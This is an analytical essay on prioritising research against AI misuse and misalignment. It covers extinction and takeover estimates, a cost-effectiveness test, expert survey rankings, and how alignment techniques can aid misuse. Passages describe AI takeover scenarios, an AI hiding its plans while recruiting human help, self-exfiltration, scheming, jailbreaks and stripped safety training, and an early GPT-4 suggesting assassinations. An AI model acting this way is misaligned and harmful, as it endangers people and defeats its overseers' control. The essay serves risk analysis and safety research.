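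Human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's population, which moderately persuaded Greenblatt that an AI takeover might do the same. His critics answered that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI could do without one. Greenblatt thinks a patient AI might still avoid early killings because they would provoke a stronger response. Even if few people died during the takeover, the AI might kill more afterwards. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI with lasting control would have plenty of time and, even without advanced technology, could get some people to kill the others. This argument shows that an AI could kill everyone but doesn't establish whether it would want to.

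Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses historical comparisons rather than guesses about motives, including the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans and the effects of past inventions. Depending on how he combined these comparisons, the average chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 was between 0.03 and 4 percent. The average chance that AI controls the resources humans now have was much higher, at 16 to 26 percent. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and full of subjective choices, but it gives some support to the idea that AI could take control without killing everyone.

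All of these numbers are highly speculative. Levin says the same of the subject, and Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes". Both doubt that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what most people do, since even a takeover that spared everyone would leave humanity powerless. These disagreements matter more to a funder who counts only deaths.

### Whether people could kill everyone

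One claim about extinction risk is that people who misuse AI would leave survivors. A RAND Corporation study led by Michael Vermeer examined how hard it would be to kill everyone. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat. The team asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.

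Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave over 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 percent lethality. Producing a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could also make the whole planet uninhabitable.

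The main obstacle to a pandemic that kills everyone is that some communities would isolate themselves. Isolation might not be enough against what another RAND report, *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense*, calls a "saturating" pathogen, which multiplies in the environment and threatens animals and plants as well as people. A capable adversary might also realistically combine methods, according to the original RAND study, as quoted in The Sociable.

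Vermeer's team found no route to extinction by accident. In its analysis, an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to recruit human help while hiding its plans, and keep operating after society collapsed. This partly supports Hutchinson, because few people want everyone dead and a human attacker might die before killing everyone else. But an attacker could avoid that last problem by directing a sufficiently capable AI system to finish the killing. This would still be misuse, because a person chose the goal.

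*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the survey most often quoted on these risks, is old and informal. It reports the best guesses of participants at an Oxford conference about disasters before 2100. The median estimates were 10 percent for a single engineered pandemic killing at least a billion people and 2 percent for one causing human extinction. Dividing the second median by the first roughly suggests that a pandemic on that scale would have about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. For superintelligent AI, both medians were 5 percent, so the same rough calculation suggests that an AI that killed a billion people would go on to kill everyone else.

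Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt", since many biases could affect them and they left out people who gave no answer. The 2008 median for extinction from any cause was 19 percent, but later forecasts were lower. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put extinction by 2100 at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions) put it at 1 percent. Both groups thought a catastrophe that left survivors was much more likely. The median for catastrophe overall was 20 percent among experts and 9 percent among superforecasters.

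Past attacks suggest a far smaller danger from deliberate pandemics than the survey does. In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Besiroglu (2019) cites an extrapolation from historical data that gives a yearly chance of 0.0000014 for an attack killing more than 5 billion people, and a 10 percent chance that such an attack leads to extinction. Over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, the chance of extinction is about 0.0013 percent, more than a thousand times less than the survey's 2 percent. The survey also covered accidents, which may explain some of the gap. The extrapolation is also based on attackers who had no AI to help them, so separate evidence is needed on how much AI changes their abilities. The probability of extinction through misuse is therefore very uncertain, but the RAND work gives little reason to treat it as zero.

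### Intent to kill some people

Hutchinson's argument about human motives has another weakness. An attacker may want most people alive and still start something that kills nearly all of them. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify the ways that AI could lead to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. They ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, a small group of individuals or the AI itself. Unintentional omnicide is the fifth route, and any possible case fits at least one of the five.

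In Critch and Tsimerman's example for institutions, robotics companies are fighting their own governments. One company releases lethal pathogens and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies, even though the company needed other people alive to bargain with. In the example for states, rival governments program fleets of armed drones to respond automatically when an enemy crosses a border. Each response triggers another, and the war continues even as the people behind it die out. Critch and Tsimerman count both cases as intentional because somebody meant to kill some of the victims.

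They also describe people who actually want everyone dead. Some seek justice for past genocides or environmental destruction, some want to end suffering, and others want AI to replace humanity or see killing everyone as the ultimate display of power. The groups they describe rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works. Such motives are rare, but a small group might be enough if AI made the attack easy.

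Three of the five routes therefore begin with human intent, but this count doesn't show how likely they are, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities. Their "almost all" also includes mass-casualty catastrophes, such as the company's plague if its survivors could rebuild. The unintentional route is harder to classify as either misuse or misalignment. In the example, robots gradually take over the economy and politics, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and people starve though nobody planned it. This is mostly a structural risk, so research on misuse and misalignment would not cover every way that everyone could die.

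### Taking power without killing many people

Misuse could also ruin humanity's future even if few people died. If a small group orders AI systems to help it seize a government and the systems do so, the harm counts as misuse because people directed it. It still counts as misuse if the group runs the company that built the systems.

Hutchinson gives several reasons for taking the danger of someone using AI to seize power more seriously than before. If AI advances fairly quickly but not overnight, ambitious people will have time to plan how to use it, while governments will have too little time to adapt. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and advanced AI might let a ruler live indefinitely, perhaps as a digital copy. On the other hand, new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI would bring much more of it. Hutchinson remains unsure whether such a seizure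 matters as much as extinction, because the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade.

MacAskill puts the chance of an event before 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1 percent, because AI that replaced humans would probably settle space itself, and if a plague killed everyone, another technologically capable species would probably evolve. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation above 50 percent. He therefore cares most about who or what guides the future, and a human dictator could guide it as badly as a misaligned AI. Participants he surveyed at a summit on existential security ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risk fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warns of probable selection bias.

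A seizure of power might also make extinction more likely. Another commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that a totalitarian ruler might hand more and more control to an AI to stay in power, which would make it easier for that AI to take over later.

### Four combinations

Misuse and misalignment could each lead to mass death or to extinction.

| | Mass death, with recovery possible | Extinction |
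|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A small group uses an AI system to develop a pathogen, which kills one person in ten before vaccines and isolation stop it. | A group that wants everyone dead releases several pathogens and directs AI systems to find and kill isolated survivors. |
| **Misalignment** | An AI system starts a pandemic during an attempt to seize power, and people then defeat it. | AI systems with full control expand their industry until Earth is uninhabitable, and protect nobody. |

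The common pairing corresponds to the top left and bottom right cells. Those may well be the more likely outcomes of each danger, but a funder can't ignore the other two cells. A dictatorship established without bloodshed doesn't fit in either column.

Someone who cares only about extinction still has some reason to fund misuse research. Suppose that one in every thousand mass-casualty catastrophes caused by misuse would kill everyone, and that this funder considers extinction 10 million times worse than any of the others. The single extinction then matters about 10,000 times as much as the other 999 catastrophes combined. Misalignment research may still be a better use of the money if misalignment is much more likely to cause extinction or its risk is easier to reduce. Within misuse research, this funder would prioritize work on pathogens that could reach isolated communities.

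Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about 4 billion people on average. That is five times as many as a misuse catastrophe that killed one person in ten. A funder who counted only those deaths would value preventing a takeover as much as preventing such a misuse catastrophe if the catastrophe were five times as likely. Failed takeovers could kill many more people, and Greenblatt notes that some measures might reduce those deaths even if they could not prevent a successful takeover in the long run.

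## Testing whether research helps against both risks

Funders who disagree about R may still support some of the same actions. Baum (2015) looked for such actions in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*. He accepts the argument that people should prevent global catastrophes for the sake of humanity's far future, thousands or even billions of years from now, but he doubts that it motivates many people. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved in 20 years at 25 percent a year, and lives saved in a century at 8 percent a year. At those rates, those people valued one life saved today as much as about 87 saved in 20 years, or about 2,200 saved in 100 years.

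Baum therefore went through eight kinds of catastrophe, from environmental change to encounters with extraterrestrials, looking for measures that people with no interest in the far future would support. He found two reasons for them to act. Almost all of these disasters could happen fairly soon, and measures against them can have co-benefits, meaning advantages unrelated to catastrophe. Energy-efficient buildings save their owners money, and better public health services are worth having however bad the next pandemic is. Baum also recommends mainstreaming, which means fitting a measure into something people already do, as when a coastal town includes storm surge protection in its ordinary planning.

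Baum's main AI example is a system designed to be "friendly" to humanity, which would avoid causing a catastrophe and could also help with other social problems. By contrast, giving up a dangerous technology altogether would also mean losing its benefits. Baum thinks only concern for the far future might justify a sacrifice that large, or a permanent blockade of islands such as Japan and the United Kingdom to keep out pandemics.

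He concludes that people could probably remove a large majority of the total risk without any appeal to the far future. He gives no figures and lists quantitative analysis as future work. His argument is mainly about what would persuade people to act. A co-benefit can make a measure worth having, but a funder with a fixed budget also needs to know whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Three claims about robust value

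Someone who says a line of research is valuable under every worldview could mean that it does some good under all of them, that it is close to the best use of the money under all of them, or that it is the best use under all of them.

A project does some good if it makes mass death or extinction less likely and makes neither more likely, because its value is then positive at every R. Most of Baum's measures meet this standard, as would much ordinary AI safety research.

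One project is rarely the best under every worldview. If two funders ranked 76 projects by unrelated standards, the chance that the same project topped both lists would be 1 in 76. The standards here are surely related, which raises the chance, but it can still be small. Suppose the two sets of scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. With only two projects, the same one ranks first by both standards two-thirds of the time. As the list grows, the chance that one project tops both rankings falls towards zero, because a long list usually contains a project that is slightly worse than the leader by one standard and clearly better by the other.

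Specialisation makes it even rarer for one project to be the most cost-effective way to reduce the risks of both mass death and extinction. A refuge may help humanity survive a catastrophe, but it saves few lives. Vaccines stockpiled for billions of people could save far more, but would do little to prevent extinction if they failed. Redesigning either one to serve the other's purpose would probably make it worse at its own. A researcher who claims that one project is the most cost-effective against both risks may be right, but needs separate evidence for each.

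Funders with different worldviews would gain most from research that is close to the best under every one of those views, since they could all support it while giving up little of their own aims. Whether a project qualifies depends on how its effects compare with those of work aimed at only one of the two risks.

### The test

Three hypothetical projects have the same cost. Project M lowers only the chance of a mass-casualty catastrophe, by m. Project A lowers only the chance of extinction, by a. Project D lowers both chances, by dₘ and dₐ respectively. M and A are the best specialised projects available, so dₘ is smaller than m and dₐ is smaller than a.

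If a funder puts a share x of the money into M and the rest into A, the mix lowers the chance of mass death by xm and the chance of extinction by (1 − x)a. D beats this mix on both counts if x is less than dₘ/m and greater than 1 − dₐ/a. A share that meets both conditions exists exactly when

dₘ/m + dₐ/a > 1

We can express D's effect on each danger as a fraction of what the project specialising in that danger achieves, then add the two fractions. If the sum is more than one, D is better than some mix of M and A at preventing both mass death and extinction, so nobody should prefer that mix to D, whatever their R.

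The same condition decides whether D is ever the best single choice. Measured in units of one mass-casualty catastrophe, M is worth m, A is worth Ra, and D is worth dₘ + Rdₐ. D is therefore the best of the three when

(m − dₘ)/dₐ < R < dₘ/(a − dₐ)

M is better when R is below this range, and A is better when R is above it. Rearranging the inequality shows that the range is empty unless the two fractions add up to more than one.

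Suppose that m is 100 chances per million, a is 2, dₘ is 60 and dₐ is 1.5. D's fractions are 0.6 and 0.75, which add up to 1.35, so D passes. D reduces both risks more than any mix that gives M between 25 and 60 percent of the money. An even split, for example, would cut the chance of mass death by 50 per million and the chance of extinction by 1 per million, compared with 60 and 1.5 for D. D is the best single choice when R is between about 27 and 120.

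| Value of each project | R = 10 | R = 60 | R = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 20 | 120 | 20 million |
| D | 75 | 150 | about 15 million |

These are the ratios for a funder who counts only people alive today, one who expects four more centuries of human life, and one who expects a very long future. D is the best option only for the four-century funder. For the other two, it still achieves 75 percent as much as the best option, and its share is no lower at any R of 10 or more.

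The specialised projects are far less reliable. A achieves only 20 percent of the best result at an R of 10, and M achieves 0.0005 percent at an R of 10⁷. Splitting the money between them helps, but even the safest split, which gives M about 44 percent, guarantees only 56 percent of the best result over the same range. D is therefore a good choice for someone who doesn't know their own R. Two funders who each back a specialised project may also get less of what both want than if they had pooled their money for D.

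Now suppose dₘ is 40 and dₐ is 0.8, so D's fractions add up to only 0.8. An even mix of M and A lowers the two chances by 50 and 1, which is more than D lowers either, so no funder who could buy the mix should buy D. This holds even though D still helps against both dangers and its backers could truthfully say that it does good under every worldview. At its most favourable R, which is 50, D is worth only 80, while M and A are each worth 100.

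Real specialised projects usually have some effect on the other danger, which makes the test harder to pass. If one misuse catastrophe in a thousand would kill everyone, M might also cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 per million. Greenblatt's estimates imply that a quarter of AI takeovers would kill everyone and that the rest would kill about a third of people on average. If A cuts the chance of extinction by 2 per million by preventing takeovers, it also cuts the chance of a takeover with survivors by 6 per million. Counting only deaths, that second reduction is equivalent to cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten by about 20 per million.

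The D that scores 60 and 1.5 still beats some mixes of these more realistic projects. A D that scored 50 and 1.1 would pass the simple test, since 0.5 + 0.55 is 1.05, but it would score lower on both measures than a mix with 42 percent for M, which scores about 54 and 1.2. So passing the simple test narrowly is weak evidence in D's favour.

Research also needs separate scores for how much it reduces mass-casualty catastrophes and extinction, whether it addresses misuse, misalignment or both. A project that reduces both risks might prevent only mass-casualty catastrophes. A project that addresses only misuse might still score well on both kinds of harm if some of the misuse it prevents would have killed everyone.

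### When extra money buys less

The calculations so far assume that doubling the funding doubles the effect. In most fields the best ideas and the most suitable researchers get funded first, so later funding has less effect.

This matters most when comparing whole programmes. Suppose a full budget achieves the same results as before, but doubling a project's results takes four times the money. Half the budget then buys about 71 percent of the full effect. If M gets 40 percent and A gets 60 percent, together they cut the chance of mass death by about 63 per million and the chance of extinction by about 1.55. Spending everything on D cuts them by only 60 and 1.5, although D passed the test comfortably when returns were constant.

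D should still get some money. With returns like these, the first dollars spent on any project achieve the most, so the best plan would spread money across all three. The figures in the test should therefore describe what the next dollar would achieve, given what everyone has already spent.

By this measure, funders who don't rank D first may still have reason to fund it. To the funder with an R of 10, D is initially worth three-quarters as much as M. If spending on M lowers M's returns by more than a quarter while D's returns stay the same, that funder should give the next dollar to D. The funder with an R of 10⁷ would switch from A to D after almost the same percentage drop in A's returns.

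A neglected project that fails the test can also start to pass. The D that scored 40 and 0.8 would pass once the returns on M and A had both fallen by more than a fifth. A popular project can stop passing. The stronger D would fail if its own returns fell by more than 26 percent while those of M and A stayed the same.

The projects may also overlap. If D stops most of the attacks that M would have stopped, funding D makes M less valuable, and adding their separate effects counts some prevented disasters twice. Shulman and Thornley's pathogen example works the same way.

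### What experts think is worth funding

Applying the test to real research requires estimates of dₘ and dₐ, which are hard to find. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives one general reason to expect research that helps against many dangers. The same AI model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so measures applied to the model itself, such as alignment techniques and input filters, can in principle reduce many risks at once. But Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked their 272 experts to rate risks, and state that they did not study which measures would work.

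In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded. About half worked in universities, and most of the others in industry or non-profits. Each respondent chose the broad categories that matched their expertise, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5.

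The statement about importance was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. O'Brien and colleagues defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The statement about tractability was that roughly $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

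| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the abilities that emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
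| Evaluating cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Scheming means secretly working towards goals the developer would reject, and situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. The top five include work aimed mainly at misuse, such as tests for weapons knowledge, and mainly at misalignment, such as tests for scheming. Monitoring and forecasting could plausibly help with both.

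Several other kinds of safety research ranked lower. Checking and applying methods for interpreting a model's inner workings came 13th, and controlling untrusted models came 15th. Defences against jailbreaks came 51st, and techniques for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour, including removing things it has learned, came 67th.

O'Brien and colleagues also identified eight areas that respondents considered highly important but not tractable on this budget. Six concern security:

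- controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces
- protecting the supply chain
- securing model weights and cryptographic keys
- isolating the computing environment
- detecting altered models or poisoned data
- stopping a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers

The other two are understanding how language models reason and getting models to reveal what they know. These eight areas scored 4.00 to 5.00 for importance but only 2.75 to 3.50 for tractability. A score of 3.5 is above the middle of the scale, so "intractable" is too strong a word for some of them, and the work on reasoning came 12th overall. The low scores mean only that respondents were less confident about what $10 million could do in two years. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting several years for much of the security work, and a government or a very rich foundation could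 reasonably make that work a high priority.

The order of the ranking is fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, its promise score would have dropped to about 18.4 and it would have fallen to sixth place. Different people rated different areas, so enthusiasm for a specialty could raise its score, and the anonymous format makes this impossible to check. The most reliable result near the top is probably the one for detecting hidden abilities in models, which ranked sixth. Sixteen people rated that area, and they agreed unusually closely.

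O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as a rough guide to where promising work lies. The broad preference for practical evaluation and monitoring over abstract theory seems more dependable than the exact ranks, because it appears across many areas. The survey is also old for this field, having closed 16 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why a higher threshold could reorder the list

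The survey's threshold of 100 deaths is eight million times lower than the death of one in ten people worldwide. The survey also covers a cyberattack that costs $10 billion and kills nobody. A respondent could therefore give an area the highest rating for preventing fairly common accidents, for preventing rare disasters that might end humanity, or for both, and the average rating doesn't show which.

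Suppose research in one area would lower the chance of an accident that kills a few hundred people by 1,000 in a million, and research in another would lower the chance of much larger disasters by 100 in a million, including 2 in a million for extinction. If the threshold for a disaster is 100 deaths, the first area reduces the chance of disaster ten times as much as the second. If the threshold is 800 million deaths, the first area doesn't reduce the chance at all, so the second helps more. Two areas with identical ratings in the survey could therefore have very different values of dₘ and dₐ.

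The promise score also doesn't measure the reduction in risk per dollar, because respondents were rating how strongly they agreed with a statement. An average of 4 doesn't mean that research would prevent twice as much harm as an average of 2. To get numbers for the test, researchers would have to ask respondents separately how much a given sum would lower the chance of mass death and the chance of extinction.

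A risk with a lower average severity can have a higher chance of the worst outcomes, as the risk ratings collected by Saeri and colleagues illustrate. For each of 24 risks, experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm over the following five years. The highest level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. By average severity, false information ranked fifth and AI misalignment fell outside the top five. But assuming organisations added no new safeguards, the experts gave misalignment about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and false information 12.8 percent. The difference may not be real, because the 95 percent confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9 to 18.1 percent.

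Even that threshold is low compared with the 800 million deaths, about one person in ten, used in earlier forecasting tournaments. Saeri and colleagues note that those tournaments produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. In their own study, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5 percent for each of the 24 risks, even with reasonable safeguards. The higher threshold probably explains much of the gap, but the forecasters also differed, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. A higher threshold might not reduce the estimates for every risk by the same proportion.

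People who think mainly about existential risk also have different funding priorities from the respondents to O'Brien's survey. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports answers from 59 attendees of a summit on existential security. They most wanted more effort on preventing humans from using AI to seize power, which 43 supported. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing misaligned AI takeover, although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more. Asked to choose up to three fields for significant extra funding, only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options, well below advocacy and policy.

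This isn't a direct contradiction, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out policy work, and the summit's participants were judging where existing efforts fell short. O'Brien and colleagues also dropped 29 areas for lack of ratings, including methods for limiting the concentration of power through AI, so their ranking has no score for the technical work closest to the summit's top concern. A critic in the comments objected that the summit's organisers had biased the answers by inviting people with similar views and encouraging them to read memos promoting the same priority. The organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but accepted that the effect was real.

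## Alignment research that can make misuse easier

Some alignment research may make misuse easier, although the test for research that reduces both risks relied on the assumption that no project makes either risk worse. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers or users want. A system that reliably does this is less likely to seize power for itself, but it is also more useful to anyone who wants to do harm.

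### Two ways for general AI to go wrong

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present this as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They assume such a system could overpower humanity if it tried. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, power and resources help with almost any goal, so a misaligned AGI would have a reason to take control from people whatever it ultimately wants.

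An aligned AGI pursues the goals of the people who control it. If those people are malicious or thoughtless, it gives them more power to act on their aims than any earlier technology did. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions, so the plan works only if somebody has already solved much of the alignment problem. Techniques that give fine control over an AI system's behaviour may therefore lower the risk of AI takeover and raise the risk of misuse.

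Sharadin disputes the claim about takeover, arguing that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power and that seeking it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AGI could take over with few downsides. They add that commercial pressure favours open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight", and that more power nearly always serves such goals. Other critics expect AGI to act on a jumble of learned habits rather than pursue one goal consistently. But training selects for useful habits, and seeking power can be one of them. These replies make the danger credible, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

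Simon Friederich thought that alignment makes misuse easier by definition, since a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who discuss his earlier work, disagree because the answer depends on whose goals the system serves. If it gives weight to everyone whose interests matter morally, it won't disregard some people's interests to serve its operators. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to carry out a tyrant's plans, or it might be just controllable enough for someone to use it in one catastrophic attack and still be dangerous by itself. Whether reducing misalignment risk increases misuse risk therefore depends on what particular techniques do.

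### Fixed values and changing instructions

A system is statically aligned with a group if its goals match the group's goals now, even if they later diverge. It is dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching as the group's goals change, either because its goal is to do whatever the group currently wants or because some process keeps updating the system.

Dynamic alignment carries less risk of misalignment than static alignment, but more risk of misuse. Suppose a company trains a model on values that rule out building weapons, and a general then takes over the company. A statically aligned model would still refuse to build weapons, while a dynamically aligned one would start building them. But if the company finds it has instilled the wrong values, the dynamically aligned model would accept new ones, while the statically aligned model would keep the old ones.

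Green (2024), in *Static vs Dynamic Alignment*, prefers dynamic alignment because dynamically aligned systems would accept correction and adapt when people change their minds. Green also argues that developers are more likely to produce static alignment, which takes a simpler training procedure. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current methods produce. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, while training it to match one recorded set of human preferences seems to produce static alignment.

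### Three ways of steering a model

The most widely used alignment techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers the second model scores highly. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, adds a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow the list, and an AI system then replaces people in judging which answers are less harmful.

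Companies use these methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless, and those aims affect misuse differently. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested several models on 64 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, taking 256 answers to each. A language model trained to predict human ratings scored the answers from 0 to 4. The model trained only to be helpful became more harmful as training went on, while those also trained to be harmless became less so. The researchers warn that the scale may be poorly calibrated because raters grade differently. In a separate comparison, the helpful-only model also did worse late in training, and they thought this was probably because it had become more willing to help with dangerous tasks such as making anthrax.

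Bai and colleagues also acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems", because it makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend. They thought the stage in which a model rewrites its own answers might be especially accessible, because it doesn't require an efficient system for reinforcement learning. The procedure doesn't depend on the principles being good, so a malicious developer could substitute a different list. Bai and colleagues also worried about a risk that comes more from carelessness than malice. A method that needs less human feedback lets companies release models that people have hardly observed, and these may fail in ways nobody foresaw.

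In representation engineering, researchers train a small classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, when the model is representing something such as honesty. They then insert or alter that representation while the model runs. The same operation can make the model more or less honest, and more or less inclined to seek power. Using the technique for harm takes no extra ingenuity, but it does require access to the model's internal activity, which ordinary customers lack.

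Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, which means accepting correction from outside, including changes to their goals, so that developers can fix their mistakes. Anyone with the authority to correct such a system can also repurpose it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AGI with its own goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. A fully corrigible AGI would lack this protection. How much that matters depends on who can issue corrections. If several independent people had to approve each change, no one of them could redirect the system alone, but all of them together still could.

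### Users, developers and thieves

Whether alignment helps a wrongdoer depends on who the system is aligned with. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. Most developers don't want customers to use their chatbots to make biological weapons. A better-aligned model is more likely to refuse a customer who tries, so it is less useful to them.

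Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less reassured, because users keep finding ways around refusals. When a refusal fails, the training that made the model helpful and honest also makes its dangerous answers better. If AGI's defences were as easy to get around as those of the models they studied, they would expect an ill-intentioned user to cause a catastrophe eventually.

A model that refuses harmful requests on its developer's behalf offers no protection when the developer is the wrongdoer. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, and give the example of a totalitarian government that uses AI systems aligned with it for mass surveillance. Alignment helps such a government by making the systems more useful and less likely to act against it. Developers with good intentions may also come under the control of somebody with bad ones. For example, a government could force a company's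 engineers to retrain a model.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, or downloads weights that a company has published, can do what the model's developer can. Guest and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which researchers removed most of a large language model's safety features for a few hundred dollars, using consumer-grade computers. Refusal training therefore offers little protection once others have the weights, so its value against misuse depends on how well the company guards them.

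### Compared with what?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base their argument on the claim that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, and perhaps often impossible, without any alignment. This is plausible for a lasting dictatorship, which needs systems that follow orders for years, but less so for someone who wants only destruction. The GTG-1002 spies succeeded against some targets with a model whose reports they couldn't fully trust. A reckless person who released agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might do great damage with hardly any control over what the agents did next.

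The comparison with an unaligned model is also unrealistic. Companies would make their models helpful even if nobody funded safety research, because customers pay for help. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that shows what such a model might look like. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI apparently never intended to release that version, and it trained the model further to refuse such requests. Refusal training is alignment work, and it lowers the risk of misuse compared with training a model only to be helpful.

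The trade-off remains for methods that spread to bad developers, but a funder should count only the misuse that the funded research adds. If a company would have developed the same method a few months later for commercial reasons, the research adds a few months of misuse risk.

Some increase in misuse risk may be worth accepting. Suppose a technique lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 8 in a million, as project A did in the earlier example. If preventing a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten has a value of 1, then on Greenblatt's estimates the technique is worth 2R for the extinctions prevented and about 20 for the other deaths prevented. If misuse of the technique also raises the chance of such a catastrophe by x in a million, its net value is about 2R + 20 − x. A funder with an R of 10 should accept an x of up to about 40, and one with an R of 60 an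 x of up to about 140. At an R of 10 million, almost no increase in recoverable disasters would outweigh the benefit.

A technique with a high R can still do more harm than good if the extra misuse would do permanent damage. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship and a takeover that spares people would each destroy nine-tenths of the future's value. Lowering the chance of takeover by 8 in a million is then worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 7.4 in a million. If the technique also raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 10 in a million, that is as bad as raising the chance of extinction by 9 in a million, which outweighs the benefit. People who care most about the long future therefore have reason to worry more about who controls aligned systems than about whether a customer can get harmful instructions from one.

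A technique that raises the overall chance of mass death can't pass the test for research that reduces both risks, because one of its two fractions is negative and the other is at most one. A funder with a high R may still do best to fund it, preferably alongside work that reduces misuse.

### Fear of a rival

Worry about misuse can also increase the risk of misalignment. Suppose the head of an AI company distrusts the people running rival companies and believes that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else. That person will most fear a rival building AGI first and misusing it, and the obvious remedy will be to build it sooner. A government that fears a foreign power can reason in the same way. Either can reach this conclusion with good intentions if it believes it is more responsible than its competitors. But people who think alignment is hard will see racing as one of the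 worst things anyone could do, because it leaves less time to solve the problem. Most other precautions, such as audits, licensing and better protection of model weights, are attractive whichever danger one fears more.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two powers. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives each power a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

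Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that these payoffs misdescribe the situation. A misaligned AGI would threaten the country that built it as well as the loser. If governments believe that AGI brings domination, they also have a motive to attack before a rival can finish it. Winning may also be worth less than it seems, because the winner might not be able to dominate the others. Suppose these considerations cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Holding back is then the best response to a rival that holds back, although racing is still the best response to one that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against such a rival, but they think this certainty is implausible and that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, can influence what the rival does.

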